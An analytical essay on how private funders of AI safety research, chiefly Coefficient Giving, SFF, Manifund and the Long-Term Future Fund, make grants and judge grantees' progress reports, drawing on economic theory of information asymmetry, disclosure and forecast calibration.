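# Self-reporting, information asymmetry and conflicts of interest in evaluating AI safety grants

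## How are AI safety grants made and judged?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. It covers technical research (how to test what a model can do, train it to behave as intended, and notice when it does not), policy work, and training people for both. Governments and AI companies fund some of this, and much of the rest depends on private philanthropy. A donor provides money, and a grantmaker investigates applications and decides or recommends which to fund. The person or organisation that receives the money is the grantee. The grantee later gives the funder a progress report, which describes what it did with the grant and what resulted. When the grantee asks for more money, this report is often a large part of the evidence the funder has.

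### The funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest private funder by a wide margin. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the change in a press release and explained that it now advised several major donors, after previously working mainly with one. That donor, Good Ventures, is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is still its main source of money.

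Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in the whole previous year. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Across all its causes, which include global health and animal welfare, Coefficient gave over $1 billion in 2025, according to its chief executive's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). It was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). On these figures, AI safety would rise from roughly a third of Coefficient's giving in 2025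 to roughly half in 2026.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders as of November 1, 2026. Its entries for 2025 add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient accounts for $409 million, or 72 percent. Manifund's figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it counts every grant from two Coefficient funds. With Coefficient's figure, the share is about 69 percent. The entries for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, with Coefficient at 54 percent. These totals are rough because several of the 2026 figures are targets and some money is counted twice, since Coefficient gives to organisations that then make their own grants. The biggest newcomer, the OpenAI Foundation, is listed at $250 million but had not yet published a list of its AI safety grants.

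Instead of employing permanent grantmakers, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) invites about a dozen part-time recommenders for each round. Each separately states how much a further dollar would be worth at each applicant organisation. Software turns those judgements into a list of grants, and the donor decides how much weight each recommender gets. The donor has mostly been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put the 2025 total at $34.92 million, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that about 86 percent of the money went to AI. The main round of 2026 came to $63.13 million across 115 grants. Moskovitz, whose family provides most of Coefficient's money, supplied $29.03 million of that, nearly half the round, so the field has fewer large donors than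 funders.

Manifund, founded in 2023, is a platform where applicants post proposals publicly. Donors can fund a project directly or give a budget to a "regrantor", who chooses which projects to fund. In the first ten months of 2026, Manifund distributed $7.05 million to about 167 projects, an average of about $42,000 each.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made grants of about the same size for nine years. It started in 2017, when AI safety had few other funders, and pooled donations for individuals and small projects. By the time it closed in August 2026, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), written by one of the fund's managers, says it closed because other funders now run programmes for small grants, the managers had other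 work that seemed more valuable, and grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses SFF's method and is open to any donor. About $0.9 million more became a seed grant for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. Its typical grant is $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. As of November 1, it had published no grants.

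### One grant, from first call to renewal

A small American nonprofit that wants two years of funding to study how to monitor AI agents might apply to Coefficient Giving, whose procedure is the best documented. Its *Grantmaking Process* sets out five stages.

Coefficient usually finds its grantees itself, though it also runs open calls. An investigator (its term for the grantmaker in charge of a case) talks to the nonprofit and, if interested, writes a short note for senior colleagues. At this point the investigator has a pitch, and the nonprofit knows what the pitch left out, which might be an approach it tried and dropped last year or another funder's tentative promise to pay. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Commons and was also an LTFF manager, wrote in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) that applicants have every reason to sell themselves hard, and that this often makes evaluation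 adversarial.

The investigation itself takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator asks about the planned work, the case for its impact, likely obstacles and what the group would do with a larger or smaller sum. Most of the answers come from the applicant, but at this stage the funder can also consult other sources. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), the grantmaker Trevor Levin described asking early on which piece of evidence would be most likely to change the decision, then looking for it, for instance by calling an expert for fifteen minutes. Chris Bakerlee, a colleague in biosecurity, described reviewing a proposal for a fellowship on AI and biology. In a little under two months, Bakerlee tested the applicants' assumptions, checked their track record with colleagues, asked for more information and suggested changes to the programme.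 Even after an investigation this careful, the people in the nonprofit know things that reference calls are unlikely to reveal, such as whether the lead researcher believes the timetable in the proposal.

Other funders have far less time per application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires its recommenders only to skim each eligible application. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that recommenders in the latest round faced over 200 applications with an official allowance of 30 hours. That is under nine minutes each, before any meetings. (Mowshowitz put in more than the allowance, as in earlier rounds, and still felt starved for time.)

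Coefficient's investigator then writes up the case, and the approvers usually decide within a week or two without going back to the applicant. Since a reform in 2026, a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. The process can now be very quick. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute planned by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. The approver mostly sees the investigator's account of what the applicant reported. This decision largely determines whether a grant is made, because over 99.5 percent of grants approved at this stage end up funded.

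The payment stage adds legal checks but little scrutiny of the proposed work. Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to a partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which does the due diligence and sends the money. For an American charity, the partner usually checks only that its charitable status is active, according to Coefficient Giving's *Public – Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and 50 days for American universities.

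Once a grant is made, the funder sees very little of the work. The nonprofit's staff see nearly all of it, including how they divide their hours, which experiments failed, and whether they are still doing the project they proposed. The investigator typically checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form, and by default Coefficient doesn't ask for a formal written report. The funder can read whatever the nonprofit publishes, but publications tend to leave out unsuccessful work.

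When a grant that is eligible for renewal nears its end, Coefficient investigates again, this time with more attention to progress. In one of its guides, it asks grantees for a list of their organisation's top accomplishments, with evidence of progress towards the grant's goals, and a set of new goals. The grantee chooses which accomplishments to list. Renewals can be large. In 2026 Coefficient renewed its support for the research group Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given in the previous four. SFF has no renewals as such. A past grantee applies again, and because the recommenders change from round to round, the people who judge the new application may never have followed the first grant.

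### Why the results are hard to see

The harm that AI safety work is meant to prevent lies mostly in the future, and if it never comes, nobody will be able to say which grants helped. A vaccine funder can count doses and, with more effort, deaths, but AI safety funders look at proxies such as papers, hires or citations. The LTFF told donors on its fund page, as reproduced by the listing site Granted AI, that organisations must rely on proxy measures and that there is no robust way to know whether doing well on them improves the long-term future.

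The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few large successes to make up for the rest. This seems a sensible way to fund early research, but it means evaluators can learn almost nothing from a disappointing result, because a promising project that failed and a year of idling can lead to the same short report.

Even when a grantee succeeds, it can be hard to tell how much the grant contributed. According to *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund regrantor Joel Becker gave the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 in October 2023 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. The grant looks excellent, but no one can observe whether Long would have founded Eleos without it. The post says the money let him do research instead of applying for jobs, which makes a real effect plausible.

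Finally, few people are in a position to judge the research. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and that the organisation had hired some of its generalists straight out of university. The manager who announced the LTFF's closure thought grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply without many years of prior experience. The LTFF had dealt with this by relying on part-timers who spent most of their week running organisations or doing research of the kind it funded. Such people understand the work better, but they are also more likely to know the applicants.

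### Four terms and two problems

Economists have names for most of what can go wrong in grantmaking. *Information asymmetry* means that one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. For example, a team might ask for a renewal without telling the grantmaker that its best engineer is about to leave. *Moral hazard* is the risk that a grantee acts differently after being paid because the funder cannot observe the work. A researcher with a year's grant for one project might spend four months of it on another. *Adverse selection* is the tendency of a less informed funder to end up with applicants that better informed funders turned down. A new donor might fund a group that three experienced grantmakers rejected for reasons they discussed only in private.

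A *conflict of interest* is a private interest or relationship that could influence, or appear to influence, an official decision. When the LTFF closed, its managers sent part of the remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a platform founded by one of them, Habryka. The platform waived its 5 percent fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A reader replied that fees mattered less than personal ties, because the field is so small that many recipients would surely be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money.

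That reader had noticed that the person judging a grantee's account may be partial. This is separate from the problem that runs through the life of a grant, which is that the account itself may be slanted, because the grantee knows more than the funder and wants the next grant. An independent check of the results helps with a slanted account, but does nothing about a grantmaker who wants to believe it. A stranger who replaced a partial grantmaker would still be reading the same report, probably with less background knowledge.

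Grantmakers can also be partial to organisations they helped to create, even if they aren't friends with the founders. Coefficient increasingly identifies a gap in the field, recruits a founder to fill it and helps to plan the new organisation. This may well produce better projects than waiting for applications. But when the organisation's grant comes up for renewal, the investigator may be assessing a plan they helped to write and a founder they chose.

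## What can a funder learn from a progress report?

Coefficient Giving doesn't require formal written reports by default. The exceptions are mostly for legal reasons. Individuals, companies, foreign organisations without American tax-exempt status and projects that involve lobbying typically have to send a short account of their work or spending. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pays certain grants on Coefficient's recommendation, collects some of these reports for its own regulatory purposes. Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* says that the organisation typically doesn't see those reports and doesn't use them when it considers a renewal. It encourages grantees to spend minimal time on them.

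Coefficient learns about progress mainly from periodic check-ins, in which the grantmaker asks how the work is going, what difficulties have come up, and what happened with any questions left open when Coefficient approved the grant. Small grants may have no check-in at all. When the check-in is a phone call, the only record of the grantee's account may be the grantmaker's notes. Coefficient has no public rule on whether anyone else reads or checks those notes. By default, its website gives only basic information about a grant, such as its purpose and why Coefficient funded it.

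The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has no reporting requirements of its own. According to its FAQ, updated in March 2026, SFF only recommends grants, so any duty to report would come from whichever body pays them. SFF generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which handles philanthropy for Jaan Tallinn, pays the grants that go to companies. Its template letter, *Grant Funding Award*, has a space for the reports the company must produce, "if any". There seems to be no general public rule for charities.

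Manifund has the clearest written terms. Its *Grant Agreement*, in the version that one AI safety grantee signed in March 2026, requires the recipient to send a progress report every six months and a final report at the end, but only if Manifund asks for them. The grant ends when the recipient marks the project as complete. Manifund can stop payment or demand money back if the recipient supplies materially misleading information, but it can reclaim only unspent money if progress is unsatisfactory. Grantees post updates on public project pages, where anyone can comment. Manifund's staff mainly check that a grant is legitimate under charity law and leave donors and regrantors to judge its impact. By the time Manifund had made about 160 grants, it had paused two because outsiders raised concerns in comments.

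Updates on Manifund can be irregular. *Understanding Trust* (2026), a brief public account of a year's funded work, says it was written mainly because Manifund had "nudged" for one. A funder may also have little to compare a report with. The agreement from March 2026 describes the project, a software library for interpretability research, in one line and leaves the fields for goals, use of funds and likely causes of failure blank. The line is in the past tense, so the money may have rewarded finished work. For future work, blank goals would let a grantee call almost any outcome progress.

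The LTFF required progress reports from all its grantees. One of its managers said in a question-and-answer session that the charity housing the fund needed the reports for due diligence, and that they documented how the grantee had spent the money. There appears to be no public rule on whether the reports are published. EA Funds tells donors that a full-time team tracks outcomes for the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, but it does not seem to have published any rule on what grantees must report or who checks it.

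### Review at reapplication

In 2019 a reader asked the LTFF how it planned to follow up on its grants. Oliver Habryka replied that he would like follow-ups, but that good ones required continuous engagement and the managers were short of time. For the time being, he expected to evaluate a past grant when the grantee applied for another. He thought many would reapply, which would give decent coverage, and that he would evaluate grants better when a real decision depended on it. The practice was much the same at the time of the later question-and-answer session. The managers examined past work in detail when a grantee wanted a renewal, and otherwise looked back informally at a few grants, mostly ones that had been controversial or had gone especially well or badly.

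LTFF managers were short of time. Linch (2022), in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, described them as usually "very part-time", doing grantmaking on top of long hours in other jobs. The fund specialised in small grants, and five hours of follow-up on each of its roughly 820 grants would have taken about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work.

Still, this arrangement lets grantees choose which grants the fund examines. A researcher may never apply again if their project failed and they took a job in industry, or if they did so well that a larger funder took over. If the first case is more common than the second, a fund that looks only at returning applicants will overestimate how well its grants have done. Returning applicants also write their accounts when they have the most to gain from a favorable one.

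The arrangement also depends on the same fund receiving the next application. When the LTFF closed, some grantees had presumably not yet reapplied. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* reports that a few of the managers planned to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. They may therefore receive applications from some of their old grantees. The Transformative AI Fund has a new team, and the LTFF's former head is only an adviser.

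### How much a favourable report is worth

Suppose a funder has made 100 grants and knows that 40 of the projects succeeded, but not which ones. Grantees send favourable reports on 38 of the 40 successes (95 percent) and 42 of the 60 failures (70 percent). Only 38 of the 80 favourable reports, or 47.5 percent, are therefore about projects that succeeded. Reading a favourable report raises the funder's estimate of the chance that a project succeeded from 40 percent to 47.5 percent.

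If only 20 percent of the failures sent favourable reports, there would be 12 such reports instead of 42, and the chance of success after a favourable report would be 38 in 50, or 76 percent. Getting more favourable reports from the successes would make much less difference. If all 40 reported favourably and 70 percent of the failures still did too, the chance would rise from 47.5 to just under 49 percent.

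Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the general form:

odds of success after a favourable report = odds before it × (share of successes that report favourably ÷ share of failures that report favourably)

The fraction is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36, in the first version of the example and 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, in the second. If failed projects produced favourable reports as often as successful ones, the fraction would be 1 and the funder would learn nothing.

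A funder learns far more from an unfavourable report than from a favourable one. In the first version, the funder gets 20 unfavourable reports, two from successes and 18 from failures, so the chance of success falls from 40 to 10 percent. A grantmaker with half an hour for a check-in should probably spend it on questions that could bring out bad news.

Further favourable reports may add little to the first. If each report were independent of the others, four favourable ones in a row over a two-year grant would raise the chance of success to 69 percent. But a grantee who presents weak results favourably in March will probably do so again in September. If the grantees behind the same 38 successes and 42 failures report favourably every time, the chance of success after the fourth report is still 47.5 percent, as it was after the first.

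All these percentages are invented. A real funder would find the 70 percent especially hard to estimate from its own files, because a failure that passes for a success is recorded as a success. Outside checks of results can help measure this figure. The teams behind the 42 failures need not be lying. A team that has spent two years on a research agenda will often believe the agenda is working, and in AI safety it may be a long time before anyone can prove the team wrong.

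### Why unsuccessful grantees can report success

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that take no money or effort to make and that the listener can't check. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such statements can convey when the speaker and listener want different things.

Their standard example is easy to restate in terms of grants. Suppose a project's quality is a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and only the grantee knows it. The funder wants to give a renewal of $1,000 per point, and the grantee always wants $10,000 more. If the funder believed exact scores, a grantee whose project scored 50 would claim 60, so the funder can't believe them.

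A vaguer message can still be credible. If grantees can say only "below 30" or "above 30", the funder pays each group its average, $15,000 or $65,000. A grantee at exactly 30 would like $40,000, which is equally far from both sums. Grantees below 30 prefer the smaller grant and those above prefer the larger one, so none of them gains by lying. The funder learns which group a grantee is in, but can't distinguish a 35 from a 95. Once the grantee wants $25,000 more than the funder thinks right, the funder can't learn anything from even a vague message.

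The weaker grantees in this model honestly send the lower message because they, like the funder, don't want a grant far too large for their project. That assumption seems generous. A grantee who wants the renewal however the project went never has a reason to send the lower message, so the funder should ignore both messages.

Real progress reports mix facts that a funder can check with claims that it can't. In one update on Manifund, a team studying how structure forms inside neural networks during training called its project "a major success", on the grounds that the main predictions of its approach had held up in a number of settings. A funder can read the team's papers to see which experiments it ran, but whether they amount to a major success is a judgement, and the team has an obvious interest in a favourable one. The penalty in Manifund's agreement is also much easier to apply to a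 false claim about a paper than to an optimistic reading of a real paper.

### When silence is bad news

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that a sensible listener can learn everything from a speaker who can leave things out but cannot lie. Suppose ten grantees have scores from 1 to 10, and each can prove its score or keep quiet. If all ten kept quiet, the funder would treat each as average, at 5.5, so the grantee with a 10 would do better to speak up. That lowers the average of the silent grantees to 5, so the grantee with a 9 speaks up too, and so on down the scale. Only the grantee with a 1 has nothing to gain from speaking, so the funder can safely infer that a silent grantee has the lowest score.

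This works only if the funder knows that each grantee has a score to report. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) how it fails when the listener can't tell whether there was any news. Suppose 100 research projects reach their first check-in. Fifty have no clear result yet, and 25 of those will eventually succeed. Of the other 50 grantees, 25 know they have succeeded and 25 know they have failed. Those who have succeeded report it. Those who have failed plausibly say that it is too early to tell, as do the 50 for whom that is true. Of these 75 projects, 25 will succeed, so the funder gives each a one-in-three chance. A grantee who hides a failure therefore raises the funder's estimate of the project's chance of success from zero to one in three.

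When a progress report on AI safety research doesn't mention results, the funder can't easily tell why. Six months without a result is ordinary, and a paper that hasn't appeared might be late, under review or abandoned. A grantee may also withhold details because publishing them could be harmful, and this caution can be hard to distinguish from a lack of results.

Funders can notice omissions more easily if they ask about particular promises. Timaeus, an AI safety research group that has since merged into Resolution, went through its planned projects by number in its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) on Manifund. Under the fourth, on a technique for getting round a model's safety training, it wrote "We did not do this project" and pointed to a paper on related questions. Readers would have noticed if the list had skipped from three to five, but they might not have missed the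 project in a general account of the year's highlights.

### The pull of what funders can count

Lists of promises have their own drawback, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The more strongly the employer rewards the measured tasks, the more effort the worker takes away from the rest.

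A safety researcher might split the week between writing new papers and rerunning old experiments to check whether the group's main finding holds. The funder can count the papers but probably won't hear about the reruns, which might overturn the finding. If renewal depends on papers, reruns take time away from the work that earns it, and a larger renewal gives the researcher more reason to skip them. The progress report could then be entirely accurate even though the work had become less useful.

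Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a flat wage and not reward measurable output, even when measuring it would be easy. This is a decent argument for Coefficient's light reporting, which also saves time. Grantees who don't have to report a table of outputs every quarter have less reason to chase those outputs. The argument is weaker at renewal, when a grantmaker wants to see accomplishments and the grantee will put forward the ones that are easiest to show. To avoid this, the grantmaker would have to understand the research well enough to give credit for the reruns.

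### What encourages candour?

A grantee's most obvious reason to report well is the next grant. Reputation also matters, since a reader of the report may later be hiring, choosing collaborators or giving a reference. Other funders may also see it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reserves the right to share an application with other funders, including any who want to evaluate the applicant's past work.

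A progress report on Manifund can also be an advertisement. Tan (2024) posted an update for WhiteBox Research, which runs a fellowship in AI interpretability, and listed a $61,460 grant from the LTFF as the first key achievement. Another update on the page invited people interested in funding the group to get in touch. The LTFF grant is evidence to other donors that a grantmaker liked the plan. But that grantmaker may have relied on the applicant's own account, so a donor who treats the account and the grant as separate evidence may be counting the same information twice.

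Some things do encourage candour. A grantee who expects to deal with the same few funders for twenty years has a lot to lose from a false report, provided that someone is likely to find out. Suppose a failed project has a 60 percent chance of renewal if the grantee reports success and 30 percent if the grantee admits failure, and that a funder who discovers the falsehood refuses to renew. If only this renewal matters, honesty pays only when the funder catches more than half of false reports. If the funder were more forgiving and renewed 50 percent of those who admitted failure, it would need to catch only about one false report in six. Tolerance and checking therefore work better together than either does alone. (Fear of losing later grants would lower both thresholds, while a grantee about to leave the field has less to fear.)

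Several funders try to soften the consequences of failure for grantees. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund wants its money to be "tolerant of failure". *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* explains that when Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team decides not to renew a renewable grant, it often gives another year of funding at the same level. The extra year is meant to ease the transition and isn't guaranteed. It may also let grantees discuss poor results frankly without putting anyone's salary at risk the following month. Coefficient's AI teams have not said publicly whether they do the same.

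Grantees can also find it easier to report a setback if their proposal allowed for one instead of promising only success. Lucy Farnik, who had a Manifund grant for interpretability research, reported that interpreting a language model's "goals" had turned out to be out of reach. Farnik had moved on to easier questions, such as how models represent grammatical structure. The original proposal had provided for this change, so the admission was also evidence that Farnik had followed the proposal.

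### How funders report on themselves

Donors to a fund are in much the same position as the fund itself, because they see what the grantmakers choose to report. Much of that is about grant decisions and is written before any results exist. The Long-Term Future Fund used to publish payout reports in which managers explained their grants. In its *May 2021* (2021) report, the managers wrote that they showed all these reports to grantees before publishing them and tried to balance transparency with the grantees' preferences.

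Later that year, EA Funds made public reports on grants optional for grantees. Several people had said they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. A fund manager sympathised, and gave the example of someone who needs money for mental health support and doesn't want that widely known. A reader objected to the loss of transparency. Both had a point. Because reports are optional, donors can't assume the published grants are typical of the rest.

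Manifund took the opposite approach with its regranting programme. According to the programme's Manifund page, the platform made all grant information public, including the regrantor's name and reasons, partly so that regrantors would build up a track record. It suggested that people take unsuitable grants to other funders. The Transformative AI Fund falls between the two approaches. It plans to publish quarterly reports that assess the impact of its own grants and include private grants only in the totals. It promised the first report before the end of 2026.

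Linch thought that grantmakers learn how good they are at the job from other people's feedback and from careful study of how past grants turned out, and that they learn little about it by spending extra hours on an application. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) tried an approach that takes less time than a full study. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, it began recording numerical forecasts about its grants in early 2016 so that it could later compare them with what happened.

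*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how grantmakers made and scored predictions about their grants, and gives the results. When grantmakers wrote up a proposed grant, they could fill in a table with a prediction, a probability and a date. One gave a 70 percent chance that the grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the United Kingdom by January 1, 2018. If the grant came up for renewal, the grantmaker usually scored the predictions then, as true, false or not assessed. Otherwise, they were supposed to score them once they came due.

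By March 16, 2022, there were 2,850 predictions, and 1,345 of them had come due. Grantmakers had scored 382 as true and 361 as false, and marked 115 as not assessed. The remaining 487, more than a third of those due, had no score yet. Many of these belonged to active grants waiting for a renewal decision, so they weren't a random sample.

On the 743 predictions with a clear answer, the forecasters were fairly well *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, things they gave a 30 percent chance happened about 30 percent of the time. They did worst on predictions of 90 percent or more. Only slightly over half of these came true, but there were just eight of them, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence.

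A forecaster who said 50 percent every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated on these questions, since about half came true, but the forecasts would have been useless. Prieto therefore also gave a *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217.

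In slides for a workshop that June, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, broke the score into parts:

0.217 = 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty of the outcomes)

*Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. With outcomes split about evenly, it can run from 0 to 0.25, so 0.037 is low. The grantmakers had a good sense of how uncertain they were, but only a modest ability to tell which grants would meet which goals. One likely reason is that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Habryka, explaining why the LTFF did not make formal forecasts, estimated that a useful set for his own project, the website LessWrong, took him at least five to ten hours. (The LTFF gave each application a score from −5 to +5 instead.)

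The people who made the predictions typically also scored them and learned the outcomes from the grantee, so the study has the same weakness as progress reports. This hardly matters for some predictions, because anyone can count new staff or published papers. Other predictions left more room for judgment. One gave an 80 percent chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, which was partly up to the forecaster. Another gave a 75 percent chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work "very good" after two years.

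A few generous scores could change the result. If 61 of the 743 predictions (about 8 percent) were 70 percent forecasts that grantmakers had marked true and a stricter judge would have marked false, the average would rise from 0.217 to 0.25, no better than saying 50 percent every time. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures can't rule it out. Prieto acknowledged in the slides that there was "plenty of room for gaming", even if only subconscious.

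Open Philanthropy had considered bringing in outsiders to score the predictions. Prieto gave several reasons against it: some of the information was confidential, outsiders would lack the background, and they might damage relations with grantees by pressing too hard for answers. The last reason is awkward, because a grantee's reluctance to answer is sometimes what a funder most needs to know about. But a grantmaker who depends on a grantee's goodwill for information would understandably not want an outsider to damage it.

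Two other findings limit how useful the exercise is to a funder. According to the slides, the forecasts did not seem to be getting more accurate over time, although improving them was one of the main reasons for making them. The figures also combine predictions from all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including some about vaccine trials and cage-free eggs. Only three-quarters of the focus areas did better than chance, so the overall score is a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts about its AI safety grants. Coefficient does not appear to have updated the figures since 2022.

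## What do outside checks of grantees' results find?

An outside evaluation is an assessment of a grant or funder by someone who neither made nor received the grant. A good one can show how often failed projects are mistaken for successes, which a funder needs to know to judge how much to trust a favourable report. AI safety has had only a few public outside evaluations. Medicine has had many more, because researchers write down what a clinical trial will measure before they start, and others can later compare that plan with the published results.

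*Outcome reporting bias in randomized trials* (Chan, Krleza-Jerić and colleagues, 2004) compared the outcomes that researchers had planned to measure with those reported in 68 papers, which covered 48 trials that Canada's public health research agency had agreed to fund between 1990 and 1998. In the median trial, the papers gave no data, or too little for later researchers to use, on 31 percent of the outcomes about whether the treatment worked and 59 percent of those about harm. Statistically significant results on whether the treatment worked (those that chance alone would rarely produce) had 2.7 times the odds of being fully reported that non-significant results had. If a non-significant result had a 50 percent chance of being fully reported, a significant one would have a chance of about 73 percent. In 40 percent of the trials, the primary outcome, the main measure for judging the treatment,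 differed between the plan and the paper.

Researchers' own accounts of what they had left out were unreliable. Chan and other colleagues checked a set of Danish trials in the same way and asked the people who had run them whether any outcomes had gone unreported. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, although the documents clearly showed otherwise.

A paper can also report every number and still mislead. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, in *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (2010), read 72 papers whose main result was not statistically significant. They looked for "spin", wording that makes a treatment look beneficial anyway, for instance by emphasizing a subgroup of patients who did better. They found it in the conclusions of 42 of the 72 abstracts (58 percent) and in 13 of the titles.

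A safety funder can't apply these percentages directly to its own grants. The Canadian plans listed a median of 26 outcomes each, whereas a safety grant may come with a one-line description and no list of outcomes to check. Much safety research explores questions whose answers nobody could have listed in advance, and a change of plan can be a sign of good judgement. The medical researchers were also writing for journals, and some may have given their funder a fuller account. Still, omissions and flattering wording were common among people who had passed a strict peer review and whose funder had the plan on file. AI safety grantees usually face weaker checks, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more even-handed.

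### Twenty-three grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

In 2021 Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to find out what had come of the grants that the LTFF made in November 2018 and April 2019. The fund hadn't asked for the review. Sempere did it at the suggestion of Ozzie Gooen, a colleague, and worked almost entirely from public information. This meant searching for each grantee on Google and on two websites popular in the field, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Sempere then judged whether the grant had achieved its stated purpose, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed. Every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Leaving out five grants because of a perceived conflict of interest, Sempere sorted the other 23 as follows:

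| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 percent) did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with very little information were successes, the figure would be 74 percent. As a share of the money granted, the range is wider, from 41 to 76 percent, because those six grants were larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the rest.

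Sempere was at first inclined to count a lack of information about a grant as failure. Following up on some of these grants showed this was a mistake, since some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. An outsider's search therefore misses unpublicized successes, which is the opposite bias from that of a progress report, which can omit failures.

Only two of the individual assessments are public. One covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Anyone can check these figures. The other assessment covers a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser reported that the money had kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself. Sempere, who doesn't read Russian, largely had to rely on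 the organiser's account, and judged the grant to have been as successful as expected.

Sempere decided not to publish the full version because the judgements were speculative and a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk and failed, or who hadn't failed at all. Some of the fund's managers saw it, and a few found it at least somewhat useful, but other readers can't check whether a grant belongs in the row where Sempere put it.

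One commenter on the forum pointed out that a success rate means little unless readers can see what counts as a failure, or compare it with the rate at other funders. Another asked whose expectations the grants had met. Sempere had found the results a little disappointing, while one commenter's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was taking too few risks. The table can't settle that disagreement because it doesn't show how large the successes were. A commenter also noted that the table would look the same if a single grant had produced 99 percent of the total impact.

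Gooen, who had read the full version, said that few of the grantees were surprising and that regular readers of the two websites could probably guess most of the ratings. The ratings may be predictable because reputations in the field are accurate, or because an evaluator who reads the same websites as everyone else starts with the same impressions.

### Expert reviews of MIRI's research

A web search can show that a paper exists, but not whether it is good. In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tried to assess the quality of research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that worked on the mathematical foundations of AI safety. It was considering a grant to MIRI of about $1.5 million a year.

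MIRI submitted five recent results that it thought especially noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to show what an additional researcher might contribute and partly to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of the four technical advisers reviewing the work. Two advisers read each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student, all anonymous. The academics judged qualities such as novelty and difficulty, while the advisers considered whether the results would help reduce the risks from AI. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss it.

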